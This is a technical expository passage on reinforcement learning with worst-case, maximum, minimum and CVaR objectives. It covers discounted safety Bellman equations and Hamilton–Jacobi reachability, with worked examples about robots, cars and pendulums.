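Researchers who work on the highest reward met this difficulty too, and they disagree about whether the simple recursion is valid. Gottipati and colleagues claim that their equation covers random next states and random policies, and that choosing the highest-valued action in each state gives an optimal policy. Their derivation starts correctly from the expected maximum reward, but its second line moves the average over later outcomes inside the maximum, which changes the quantity unless everything is deterministic.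 In a random environment, their updates therefore generally converge to something other than the expected maximum.

Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, show with a small example that the error can lead to the wrong policy. An agent receives a reward of 6, then chooses between a gamble on 12 or 0 and a gamble on 9 or 7, each with equal chances. The first gamble has an expected maximum of 9, since an agent that draws 0 still has its earlier 6. The second has an expected maximum of 8. The simple recursion replaces each gamble by its average before comparing it with the 6. This gives the first gamble a value of 6 and the second a value of 8, so an agent that follows the recursion chooses the worse gamble.

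Because the maximum is convex, whereas the minimum is concave, Jensen's inequality reverses, and the simple recursion underestimates the expected maximum. This error is cautious when the maximum is a reward but optimistic when it is a cost. Veviurko and colleagues point out that a line of safety research uses this kind of recursion to learn the highest future cost. In their view, the results of that research apply only when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

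Their own method gives the value function a second input $y$, the highest reward so far, and defines the value as the expected maximum of $y$ and all later rewards. They discount later rewards, so at every step they divide $y$ by $\gamma$, which keeps an old reward comparable with new ones. They prove that repeated updates converge to the true expected maximum when $\gamma$ is below 1, and conclude that the best policy has to depend on past rewards as well as the state.

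Nägele and colleagues describe their construction as effectively equivalent to this one for the maximum. The main difference is when the agent learns its score. Veviurko and colleagues change the learning algorithm, while Nägele and colleagues change the rewards instead.

Veviurko and colleagues also compared the two recursions in a maze where an agent pushes a ball towards a goal and a random action sometimes replaces the one it chose. With the extra input, the agent learned to get the ball to the goal. The same learning algorithm with the recursion of Gottipati and colleagues gave very inconsistent results. The test measured how often the ball reached the goal, so it shows how the error affected performance but not how far the learned values were from the true expected maximum.

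### The worst case over chance

If the agent cares about the worst that chance can produce, the difficulty disappears. The lowest reward over all steps and all outcomes is the same whichever way one searches, so the minimum over time and the minimum over chance can swap places. The worst-case minimum reward has the equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \min\Big(r(s,a),\ \min_{s'} V^*(s')\Big),$$

where the inner minimum runs over every next state that the action can lead to. In the example with 3, 5 and then 0 or 10, this correctly gives 0 at every state before the last step. The worst-case return has a similar equation, with a sum over time:

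$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s'} V^*(s')\Big]$$

Neither equation needs a running total or a running minimum. A plan's worst case is again a single number, and a plan with a better worst case is never a worse choice, whatever happened earlier.

Heger's 1994 algorithm, minimax Q-learning, learns the worst-case return by trial and error. It is a variant of Q-learning, which stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, ordinary Q-learning moves the stored value a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards what the agent has just seen:

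$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,Q(s,a) + \lambda\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Over many repetitions, this averages the outcomes. Heger's update, which he wrote for costs, looks like this for rewards:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(Q(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Heger's algorithm starts with high stored values and only ever lowers them. Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth either 10 or 0. Ordinary Q-learning settles near the average, but Heger's algorithm drops the value to 0 the first time the agent sees the bad outcome. It therefore doesn't need to estimate how often each outcome occurs, but a single faulty measurement can lower a value permanently.

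The algorithm also cannot react to an outcome that the agent has not seen. After 1,000 tries of an action, there is a 37% chance that a one-in-1,000 outcome has never occurred. Until it occurs, the stored value is too high.

### How fast an agent can learn the worst case

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) works out how much such an agent loses while it learns. In the paper's Worst Path setting, an agent plays many episodes of $H$ steps each, with no discounting. It knows the rewards but not which states can follow an action, and it tries to maximise its worst-case return.

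The MaxWP algorithm records which next states have followed each action. Before each episode, it computes the best worst-case policy as if these were the only possible next states, then follows it. An unseen next state can only lower the worst case, so the computed values may be too high but never too low. If an overestimate leads the agent to choose an action, the agent keeps trying that action until the bad outcome occurs and the value falls. The algorithm therefore explores the actions it needs to learn about without a separate exploration rule.

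Du and colleagues measure the loss by regret. In each episode, the regret is the worst-case return of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent used, and the total adds this up over all episodes. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total regret of MaxWP is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{H}{v(s,a)\; p_{\min}(s,a)}\, \log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the probability of the rarest next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $v(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of reaching $s$ and taking $a$ there in an episode, among all policies that can do so.

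The bound on the agent's total regret does not depend on the number of episodes, whereas Du and colleagues' bound for an agent that maximises the ordinary average grows with the square root of that number. The worst case depends only on which transitions are possible, and the agent knows that a transition is possible once it has seen it. The average also depends on every transition probability, which the agent never finishes estimating.

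The limit can still be very large because $p_{\min}$ is in the denominator. If the rarest next state has a probability of one in a million, the term with $p_{\min}$ contains a factor of a million. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two probabilities in the denominator, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general.

They leave open how an agent could tell when it has finished learning. A next state that has never appeared may be impossible or merely rare, and the agent can't be certain which after any finite number of tries. This matters less for regret than for training an agent, stopping, and then relying on its policy.

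### Ignoring how unlikely the bad outcome is

The worst case does not depend on how likely the bad outcome is, as the ferry example in the first section showed. In realistic environments, nearly every action has some tiny chance of disaster. If all the actions could end in the same disaster, they have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to choose the one least likely to end that way.

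Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, note that Chris Gaskett found the worst-case criterion too pessimistic in some situations in 2003. Gaskett proposed a compromise, which Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024), in *SQT*, describe. It mixes the highest and the lowest action values in the next state, with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

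With $\beta = 0$ this is the target of ordinary Q-learning. With $\beta = 1$ the formula takes its minimum over the agent's own actions, as if the agent might act as badly as possible from then on. Soffair and colleagues say that this matches Heger's algorithm, but Heger's algorithm takes the worst case over random outcomes and assumes that the agent will act well. In an environment without randomness, Heger's criterion is the same as the ordinary return, while the formula with $\beta = 1$ is still pessimistic.

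Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a more direct compromise. It is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, where the designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

| Chance of 0 | Average | CVaR, worst 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.99999 | 9.999 | 0 |

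A one-in-1,000 failure barely changes the average, and the worst case is the same in all three rows. The failure affects the CVaR strongly when it makes up a noticeable part of the worst 1% of outcomes, and very little otherwise.

### Why CVaR has no simple recursion

The average return and the worst-case return have simple recursions because each can be computed in stages. The overall average is the average of the next states' averages, weighted by each state's probability. The lowest outcome overall is the minimum of the next states' lowest outcomes. The average of the worst outcomes can't be computed this way, because it depends on how those outcomes are spread over the next states.

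For example, suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance, and each state has two equally likely returns. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the CVaR is the average of the worse half of the returns.

| Returns after X | Returns after Y | CVaR at X | CVaR at Y | CVaR before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 4 or 6 | 0 | 4 | $(0+4)/2 = 2$ |
| 0 or 1 | 4 or 6 | 0 | 4 | $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$ |

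The values at X and Y are the same in both rows, but the value before the action differs, so no formula that uses only the values at X and Y can give the right answer in both cases.

Du and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the objective. Their Iterated CVaR applies the CVaR at every step to the values of the possible next states, so it has a Bellman equation by construction. But it gives 0 in both rows of the example, because the worse half of the next states is X, and the worse half of the returns after X is 0. Over several steps, it repeatedly takes the worst part of what remains, so it can give great weight to very unlikely sequences of events. With $\alpha = 0.1$, five successive random steps can focus it on outcomes with a probability of one in 100,000.

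Du and colleagues defend this for applications such as an unmanned helicopter, where the agent must avoid a catastrophic state at every stage. They consider the CVaR of the total return more suitable for finance, where a bad outcome means a higher cost but not a fatal accident. But Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, say that policies from step-by-step risk measures are harder to interpret and often too conservative, and that the CVaR of the total return is closer to what people mean by risk. The total-return version fits better if a designer can state the limit as a share of missions that may go badly, because the iterated version can't be interpreted that way.

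### A Bellman equation for CVaR with memory

The CVaR of the return does have a Bellman equation if the agent remembers how it has done so far. The starting point is another way to write the CVaR of a return $G$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\ 0)\big]\Big\}$$

The number $\eta$ is a target, and $\max(\eta - G, 0)$ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall. This is an ordinary average, but it depends on the return so far, so in 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott added a budget $z$ to the state to track how far the agent is above or below its target. After solving the problem for every budget, the designer picks the best target for the chosen $\alpha$.

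Muni and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this solution. The agent gets no reward until the end, when the final shortfall is settled, so it has little to learn from before then. The update also contains no reward, only the discounted value of the next state. If a programmer starts from any bounded guess, such as zero everywhere, repeated updates converge to zero whatever the problem. The method works only if the starting guess has a special unbounded form.

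They solve this by replacing the reward at each step with the decrease in the agent's shortfall, which is negative when the shortfall grows. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the target is 5 and the original rewards are 3, −4 and 10. The shortfall starts at 5, falls to 2, rises to 6 and ends at 0, so the new rewards are 3, −4 and 6. They add up to 5, the starting shortfall minus the final one. The last reward drops from 10 to 6 because the other 4 lies above the target. Nägele and colleagues use the same method for the minimum, with rewards based on the change in the running minimum instead of the shortfall.

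When rewards are discounted, Muni and colleagues divide the budget by $\gamma$ at each step, as Veviurko and colleagues do with the highest reward. They prove that the new values are bounded and that repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting guess. Since the solution covers every budget, one training run gives policies for every $\alpha$. They also report that later work showed that a 2015 recursion, which used a different formula for the CVaR, does not find the best policy.

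The experiments used a small grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and doesn't always move as intended. They used 5,000 values across the range of budgets, 10 random seeds for training and 10,000 runs of each resulting policy. For small $\alpha$, the policies had a better CVaR than a policy that maximised the average, and as $\alpha$ fell, the robot increasingly took a longer route with fewer craters. The version that learned by trial and error closely matched the exact calculation, except when $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

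All of these tests used tables of values and a known, tiny environment, so it is still unclear how well the method works with neural networks. Dividing the budget into steps also introduces an error. Muni and colleagues prove a bound on this error, but the bound grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest close to the worst case.

A CVaR objective is simpler when it applies to the lowest reward. If the agent already tracks its running minimum $m$, its final shortfall from a target $\eta$ is $\max(\eta - m, 0)$, which depends only on the final value of $m$. A designer could therefore maximise the average of the worst tenth of all minimums by solving one ordinary problem for each target. The state would need only the running minimum added to it, as it does for the expected minimum.

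## Why can discounting be dropped, and why do many methods put it back?

When an agent adds up its rewards, discounting keeps the return finite on a trajectory that never ends and makes repeated Bellman updates converge to a single solution. The minimum of bounded rewards is finite even without discounting. The updates still need a way to converge to a single solution, though, and many methods that learn a minimum bring back a discount factor for this purpose.

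### The two jobs

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 instead of infinity, and in general rewards no larger than $R$ can't add up to more than $R/(1-\gamma)$. The lowest of many rewards between −5 and 5, by contrast, lies between −5 and 5 however long the trajectory lasts. (An endless trajectory may have no lowest reward, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The minimum then means the greatest number that none of the rewards falls below, here 0.)

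The second job concerns solving the Bellman equation, which has unknown values on both sides. The usual method is to guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, take the results as the next guesses, and repeat. The additive update multiplies any error in the next state's value by $\gamma$, so if two runs start from different guesses, each round shrinks the largest gap between their values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. An update with this property is called a contraction. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to shrink any gap to less than 1% of its original size. All starting guesses therefore lead to the same values, and the equation has only one solution.

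### What an agent gains without a discount

Without a discount, a distant disaster keeps its full weight. The table gives the present weight of a single loss of 1,000.

| Steps until the loss | Sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Sum, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Undiscounted minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 904 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 366 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.04 | 1,000 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards would accept a loss of 1,000 a hundred steps from now in exchange for a tenth of a point today. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 leaves the same problem for losses further in the future. Under the minimum, the trajectory scores −1,000 no matter when the loss comes.

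Without discounting, the minimum doesn't depend on when the worst reward occurs, so an agent that can't avoid a loss has no reason to postpone it, although a delay might give someone time to step in.

### A loop with too many solutions

Consider a state with a single action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. The lowest reward the agent will ever get is 1, so the true value is 1. The minimum equation for this state is

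$$V = \min(1, V).$$

Every number up to 1 solves $V = \min(1, V)$. The additive equation with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $V = 1 + 0.9V$, and its only solution is 10.

Repeating the update doesn't help if the first guess is too low. A guess of 5 becomes 1 after one round, which is correct, but a guess of 0 stays at 0 and a guess of −7 stays at −7. The gap between those two guesses never shrinks, so the update is not a contraction. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that the problem extends beyond single states. If no reward is below $-L$, giving every state the same value, however far below $-L$, satisfies the equation everywhere.

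Wrong solutions are always too low, at least when nothing is random. To see why, take any solution $V$ and, in each state, follow the action that attains the maximum in the equation. The value of a state is then no higher than the reward there and no higher than the value of the next state:

$$V(s_0) \le V(s_1) \le V(s_2) \le \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s_t) \le r_t \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

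So $V(s_0)$ is at most the minimum reward on this trajectory, which is at most the best possible minimum, $V^*(s_0)$. The true value function is therefore the largest solution.

This is also why the iteration should start from $\infty$ in every state. After $k$ rounds, each state's value is then the best minimum reward that the agent can guarantee over the next $k$ steps. The values can only fall from round to round, and they never drop below the true ones. With $n$ states, $n$ rounds are enough, because any path of $n$ steps visits some state twice, and the agent can repeat that loop forever without receiving a lower reward. Heger's algorithm from the previous section also starts from an optimistic guess.

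A learning agent can't easily keep its values above the true ones. It learns from samples, and when a neural network adjusts the value of one state, the values of other states change too. If the value in the loop rises from 1 to 1.2, the next update brings it back to 1, but if it falls to 0.8, the next update gives $\min(1, 0.8) = 0.8$ and the error stays. Over a long training run, such errors could make more and more good states look bad.

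Tracking the running minimum doesn't remove the difficulty, but it makes the right starting point easier to find. Once the running minimum in the loop is 1, the method's reward is 0 at every later step, and without a discount the additive equation becomes $V = 0 + V$, which every number solves. But the true values are never positive, so the usual first guess of 0 already starts from above.

### When a state is either safe or unsafe

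The extra solutions do less harm if the agent only needs to know whether it can avoid failure. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study this case without a discount. They assume a deterministic environment with finitely many actions and a set of failure states. Let $i(s)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and let $b(s,a)$ be 1 if the agent can't avoid failure after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

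$$b(s,a) = i(s) + \big(1 - i(s)\big)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. If unsafe actions have value 1 and safe actions have value 0, reversing the signs gives the minimum equation for a reward of −1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the equation has one useless solution, which they call spurious, where every action in every state is unsafe. In any other solution, the states with at least one safe action form a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, as long as it avoids the actions marked 1. They also prove that the agent can't enter this region from outside.

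For example, suppose rooms A and B contain no hazards, the agent can stay in either, and a one-way door leads from A to B.

| Rooms marked safe | Solves the equation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | This is the correct answer |
| Only A | Yes | The agent can stay in A, and nobody can get from B to A |
| Only B | No | A leads to B, so A has to be safe as well |
| Neither | Yes | This is the spurious solution |

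A wrong solution can therefore mark safe states as unsafe, but it never marks a state as safe if failure from it is unavoidable. This agrees with the argument about the largest solution, because when the signs are reversed, a solution that is too low becomes one that marks too many states as unsafe.

Castellano and colleagues keep a neural network away from the spurious solution by giving it some state-action pairs known to be safe. The agent then acts at random among the actions that the network currently classifies as safe, and records each step. The program computes the right-hand side of the equation for each recorded step and adds the step to a list of unsafe examples if the result is at least 1/2. The network trains until it classifies every example correctly, the program recomputes the labels, and the cycle repeats until the network's classifications match the new labels. This checks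 the equation only at the recorded steps, whereas the theorem requires it to hold in every state.

### The discounted safety equation

In robotics, the reward in a minimum equation is usually a safety margin, which is positive while the robot is safe and negative when it violates a constraint. One example is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the clearance the robot needs. The safety value function gives the highest minimum margin that the robot can secure from each state. If it is negative, the robot can't avoid a violation, and the states where it is zero or more form the safe set. Control engineers compute this function with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, but the computation required on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

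Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, wanted to learn the function with reinforcement learning instead. Their discounted safety equation restores the contraction:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,r(s) + \gamma \min\Big(r(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary minimum equation. For smaller $\gamma$, it mixes in some of the present margin at every step. To prove that the update is a contraction, write $TV$ for the right-hand side and take any two value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$:

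$$\begin{aligned} |TV_1(s) - TV_2(s)| &= \gamma\,\Big|\min\big(r(s), \max_a V_1(s')\big) - \min\big(r(s), \max_a V_2(s')\big)\Big| \\ &\le \gamma\,\Big|\max_a V_1(s') - \max_a V_2(s')\Big| \ \le\ \gamma \max_x |V_1(x) - V_2(x)|. \end{aligned}$$

The term $(1-\gamma)\,r(s)$ cancels in the first line. The second line holds because taking the minimum with the same number, or the maximum over the same actions, never moves two sets of values further apart.

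For the state that leads back to itself, the equation with $\gamma = 0.9$ is $V = 0.1 + 0.9\min(1, V)$, and its only solution is $V = 1$. Repeated updates now raise a guess of 0 to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on towards 1.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) and *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, both interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends immediately and the score is the current margin. Otherwise, the score is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state.

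This interpretation is only approximate over several steps, because the equation averages before taking the minimum, like the average-first rule in the previous section. Suppose the margin is 0, then 1, then −1 from there on. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives values of −1, −0.8 and −0.72, working back from the last state to the first. But an episode that ends at random reaches the violation with probability 0.81, and its lowest margin is otherwise 0, so the expected lowest margin is −0.81.

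The equation is still widely used. The 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* also describes a variant with a stronger contraction, which converges faster. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a discount factor to a reachability equation for the same reason, in a method for steering cars out of sudden danger.

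A discount does not guarantee a contraction once the agent also has a task to do. Rao and colleagues learn a second value function that combines the task rewards with the safety value. Each value function's update is a contraction if the other value function is held fixed. But the safety value depends on the policy, which comes from the combined value, and a tiny change in the combined value can switch the agent to a completely different action. They therefore learn the safety value on a faster timescale than the combined value, and prove that this method converges.

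### Why the discounted values are too optimistic

Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until a violation of −1 that the agent can't avoid. The true value is −1 all the way. Under the discounted safety equation with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value one step before the violation is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. Two steps before, it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.62$. In general, $k$ steps before the violation,

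$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^k.$$

| Steps before the violation | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.88 | −1 |
| 7 | **0.04** | −0.86 | −1 |
| 68 | **1.00** | −0.01 | −1 |
| 69 | **1.00** | **0.0003** | −1 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, states seven or more steps before the violation have a positive value, so they count as safe even though the agent can no longer avoid the violation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happens to states 69 or more steps before it. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, seven steps take 0.7 seconds and 69 steps take 6.9 seconds.

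The error is worse when the violation is small. If the car only grazes the obstacle, with a margin of −0.1 instead of −1, the formula becomes $1 - 1.1\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is positive when the collision is at least 10 steps away, instead of at least 69.

Discounting can make the value too high but never too low. The right-hand side of the discounted equation is never smaller than $\min(r, \max_a V(s'))$, since it replaces part of that minimum with $r$, which is at least as large. Discounting may therefore give an unsafe state a positive value, but it never gives a safe state a negative one. It also has the useful effect of making an agent that can't avoid a violation prefer to postpone it, because the value rises with $k$.

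As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the computed value of each state approaches its true value. But for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, a state still looks safe if the violation it leads to is far enough away. A higher $\gamma$ also slows convergence. Reducing an error to 1% of its initial size can take 44 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and about 46,000 at 0.9999.

A designer can compensate by accepting only states whose value exceeds some positive threshold. Excluding the state 200 steps before the violation at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires a threshold of at least 0.73. But that threshold also excludes any state where the agent could remain for ever at a margin of 0.7. Castellano and colleagues object that there is no straightforward way to work out which threshold a given $\gamma$ requires, and that a cautious threshold leaves the agent fewer actions to explore.

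They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The controller had five torques to choose from. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, and they trained each method five times. Their binary method failed less often during training than the discounted equation, and its final policies were almost perfectly safe. Policies from the discounted equation were completely safe only at high thresholds, where their actions were less varied.

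The optimistic bias probably explains little of this difference. The discounted method used $\gamma = 0.9999$, at which a violation as deep as the original margin looks safe only when it is at least 6,932 steps away. Learning errors are a more likely cause, especially because the contraction is so weak at that $\gamma$. The two methods also received different information. The binary method had a set of known safe examples and a failure signal, while the discounted method received the exact angle left before failure.

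### Discounting towards the best margin

A year before Fisac and colleagues published their equation, Akametalu and colleagues, including Fisac, had proposed another discounted minimum. They first considered multiplying each future margin by a discount and taking the minimum. Discounting should make distant events matter less, which in a minimum means raising their values. But multiplying a positive margin by 0.9 lowers it, so a distant safe state could determine the minimum just because it is distant.

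They fix this by subtracting the largest possible margin, $L$, from every margin before discounting. All the numbers are then zero or negative, so discounting raises them. Adding $L$ back at the end gives

$$Z(s) = \min\Big(r(s),\ (1-\gamma)L + \gamma \max_a Z(s')\Big).$$

At each step back from a violation, the value in the older equation moves a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the way up towards $L$. In the equation of Fisac and colleagues, it moves the same fraction towards the present margin. The present margin is never above $L$, so the older equation is always at least as optimistic. Suppose the margin is 1 near an obstacle but reaches 2 in an open field elsewhere, so that $L = 2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an unavoidable violation of −1 looks safe from seven steps away under the equation of Fisac and colleagues, but from only four under the older one, even if the agent can't reach the field.

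Akametalu and colleagues give a way to correct for the optimism. If the agent always reaches its lowest margin within $K$ steps, no unsafe state can have a value above $L(1-\gamma^K)$. A designer who accepts only states above that level excludes every unsafe state, but also some safe ones. The method requires a known limit $K$, and the threshold approaches $L$ as $K$ grows.

They tested the bounds on a point that a controller pushes along a line, trying to keep its position and speed within set limits. The computed safe sets lay some inside the exact one and some outside it, and came closer to it as they discounted less. When the calculation started from 0 everywhere, the discounted version came within 0.0003 of its earlier solution, while the undiscounted version failed to converge.

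Being able to start from any guess can also save time, because the solution on a coarse grid can serve as the starting guess on a finer one. For the point on a line, this cut the time on the finest grid from 1.11 to 0.24 seconds. For a pursuit game with three variables, the time fell only from 352 to 351 seconds. Starting from the solution of a similar game saved about a quarter of the time when the evader became more agile (417 to 309 seconds), but almost none when the pursuer did.

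### A discount that keeps the sign

The simplest way to discount a minimum is the one that Akametalu and colleagues rejected:

$$V(s) = \min\Big(r(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\Big)$$

Its values are hard to interpret as margins. If the agent can keep a margin of 1 for ever, the value is 0, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted margins 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on approach 0. But multiplying by $\gamma$ never changes a margin's sign, so the value is negative exactly when the agent can't avoid a violation. The following table compares this form with the others at $\gamma = 0.9$, for a margin of 1 that either lasts for ever or ends in an unavoidable violation of −1.

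| Equation | No violation | Violation in 7 steps | Violation in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted minimum, largest solution | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fisac and colleagues | 1 | 0.04 | 0.9999 |
| Akametalu and colleagues, $L = 2$ | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| $\min(r, \gamma \max V')$ | 0 | −0.48 | −0.00003 |

Only the first and last rows have the right sign in every column, and of those two equations, only the last gives a contraction. But under that equation, the values of a safe state and a state 100 steps from disaster differ by only 0.00003.

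El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, develop this form for systems that move in continuous time. They say that earlier work achieved either a contraction or exact safe sets, but not both in a single Bellman equation. Their update looks ahead over a short interval $\sigma$. It compares the lowest discounted margin during the interval with the discounted value at the end of it:

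$$V(x) = \sup_u \min\Big(\inf_{0 \le t \le \sigma} e^{-\lambda t}\, r(x_t),\ \ e^{-\lambda\sigma}\, V(x_\sigma)\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's control, $x_t$ is the state after time $t$, and $\lambda$ is the discount rate, so $e^{-\lambda\sigma}$ plays the role of $\gamma$. El-Hajj and colleagues write out the theory for reaching a target and state that the version for avoiding one, given here, is entirely analogous. The contraction proof is the same as for the equation of Fisac and colleagues, without the term that cancels.

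The result assumes that the laws of motion and the danger zone stay the same over time, and that the available controls form a closed and bounded set. The motion and the margin must both vary smoothly enough that a small change in state can't make either one jump. The margin must also be bounded, and negative only inside the danger zone. El-Hajj and colleagues leave random outcomes and hostile disturbances to future work.

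On an infinite horizon, no value can be above 0, so safe states have a value of exactly 0 and unsafe states have $V < 0$. El-Hajj and colleagues prove the result with this strict inequality, but elsewhere they use $V \le 0$, which would classify every state as unsafe. With a fixed time limit, safe states keep a positive value, but the value function needs the remaining time as an extra input.

The method was tested with neural networks on two small problems, and the results were compared with grid-based solutions. The first problem was to steer a point on a line to a target. The learned values closely matched the grid-based solution, but the point can reach the target from anywhere given enough time, so the problem had no boundary between good and bad states. In the second, a car with constant speed had to steer around a circular obstacle. The boundary of the learned safe set lined up well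 with the boundary computed without a discount.

The car problem was an easy test of the claim because any unavoidable collision was less than a second away, too soon for discounting to shrink its value much. At the speed, turning rate and obstacle size used, a car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away if it is more than about 0.6 metres from the edge. The margin was also shallow inside the obstacle, at about −0.025 in the centre. With the discount rate of 1 per second, a learning error of 0.001 could hide a collision more than about three seconds ahead.

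El-Hajj and colleagues also leave open whether the learning procedure converges. The exact update is a contraction, but after each update the program fits a neural network to the new values, which can move two value functions further apart. The program computed every training value from a known model of the motion, so these tests did not involve an agent that has to learn how its environment works.

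## How are these value functions learned, and how well have they worked?

For a system with only a few state variables and known equations of motion, a computer can calculate the safety value function on a grid. Learning becomes useful when the grid would be too large, but then nobody has an exact answer to compare the learned function with.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, and the safety margin is its distance $x$ from the wall. If its speed is $v$ and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second every second, the car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. The best the driver can do is brake fully at once, so the highest minimum margin is

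$$V(x,v) = x - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 8$, a car that is 30 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second can stop 5 metres short of the wall, so its value is 5. At 25 metres per second, the present margin is still 30 metres, but the value is about −9 and the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes such functions when nobody can write them down directly. It describes safety as a game between a controller, which tries to keep the margin high, and a disturbance such as wind or a slippery road, which tries to push it below zero. If the state $s$ changes at the rate $f(s,u,d)$ under control $u$ and disturbance $d$, the value function satisfies

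$$0 = \min\Big\{\, r(s) - V(s),\ \ \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V(s)\cdot f(s,u,d) \Big\}.$$

The second term is the rate at which the value changes when both sides play as well as they can. At every state, one of the two terms is zero and the other is not negative, so either the present margin is the lowest the controller will have to accept, or the value stays constant as the system moves. For the car, the rate of change is $-v + vu/b$, where $u$ is the braking. This is zero at full braking and negative with weaker braking, which uses up some of the 5 metres.

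A disturbance can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. If the road can reduce the braking from 8 to 6, the car at 20 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, and the state's value falls from 5 to about −3.

Akametalu and colleagues describe the usual way to solve the equation on a grid. The program starts by setting the value of each grid point to that point's margin. For each point, it calculates where the system would be a moment later under each combination of control and disturbance, and estimates the value there from the surrounding grid points. It finds the lowest value that any disturbance could cause under each control, and chooses the control for which that value is highest. The point's new value is the smaller of this result and its margin. The program repeats this for the whole grid until the values stop changing.

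### Why grids run out

The number of grid points multiplies with every state variable. The table assumes 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car and the wall | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | A car's position and heading | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | A craft's position, tilt and their rates of change, in a vertical plane | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
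| 18 | A simulated running robot | $10^{36}$ | $8 \times 10^{24}$ terabytes |

A coarser grid helps a little. With 30 points per variable, the six-variable problem needs only about 6 gigabytes, but a thin obstacle may fall between the points. With 18 variables, even 10 points per variable would need 8 million terabytes. According to the 2024 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six variables.

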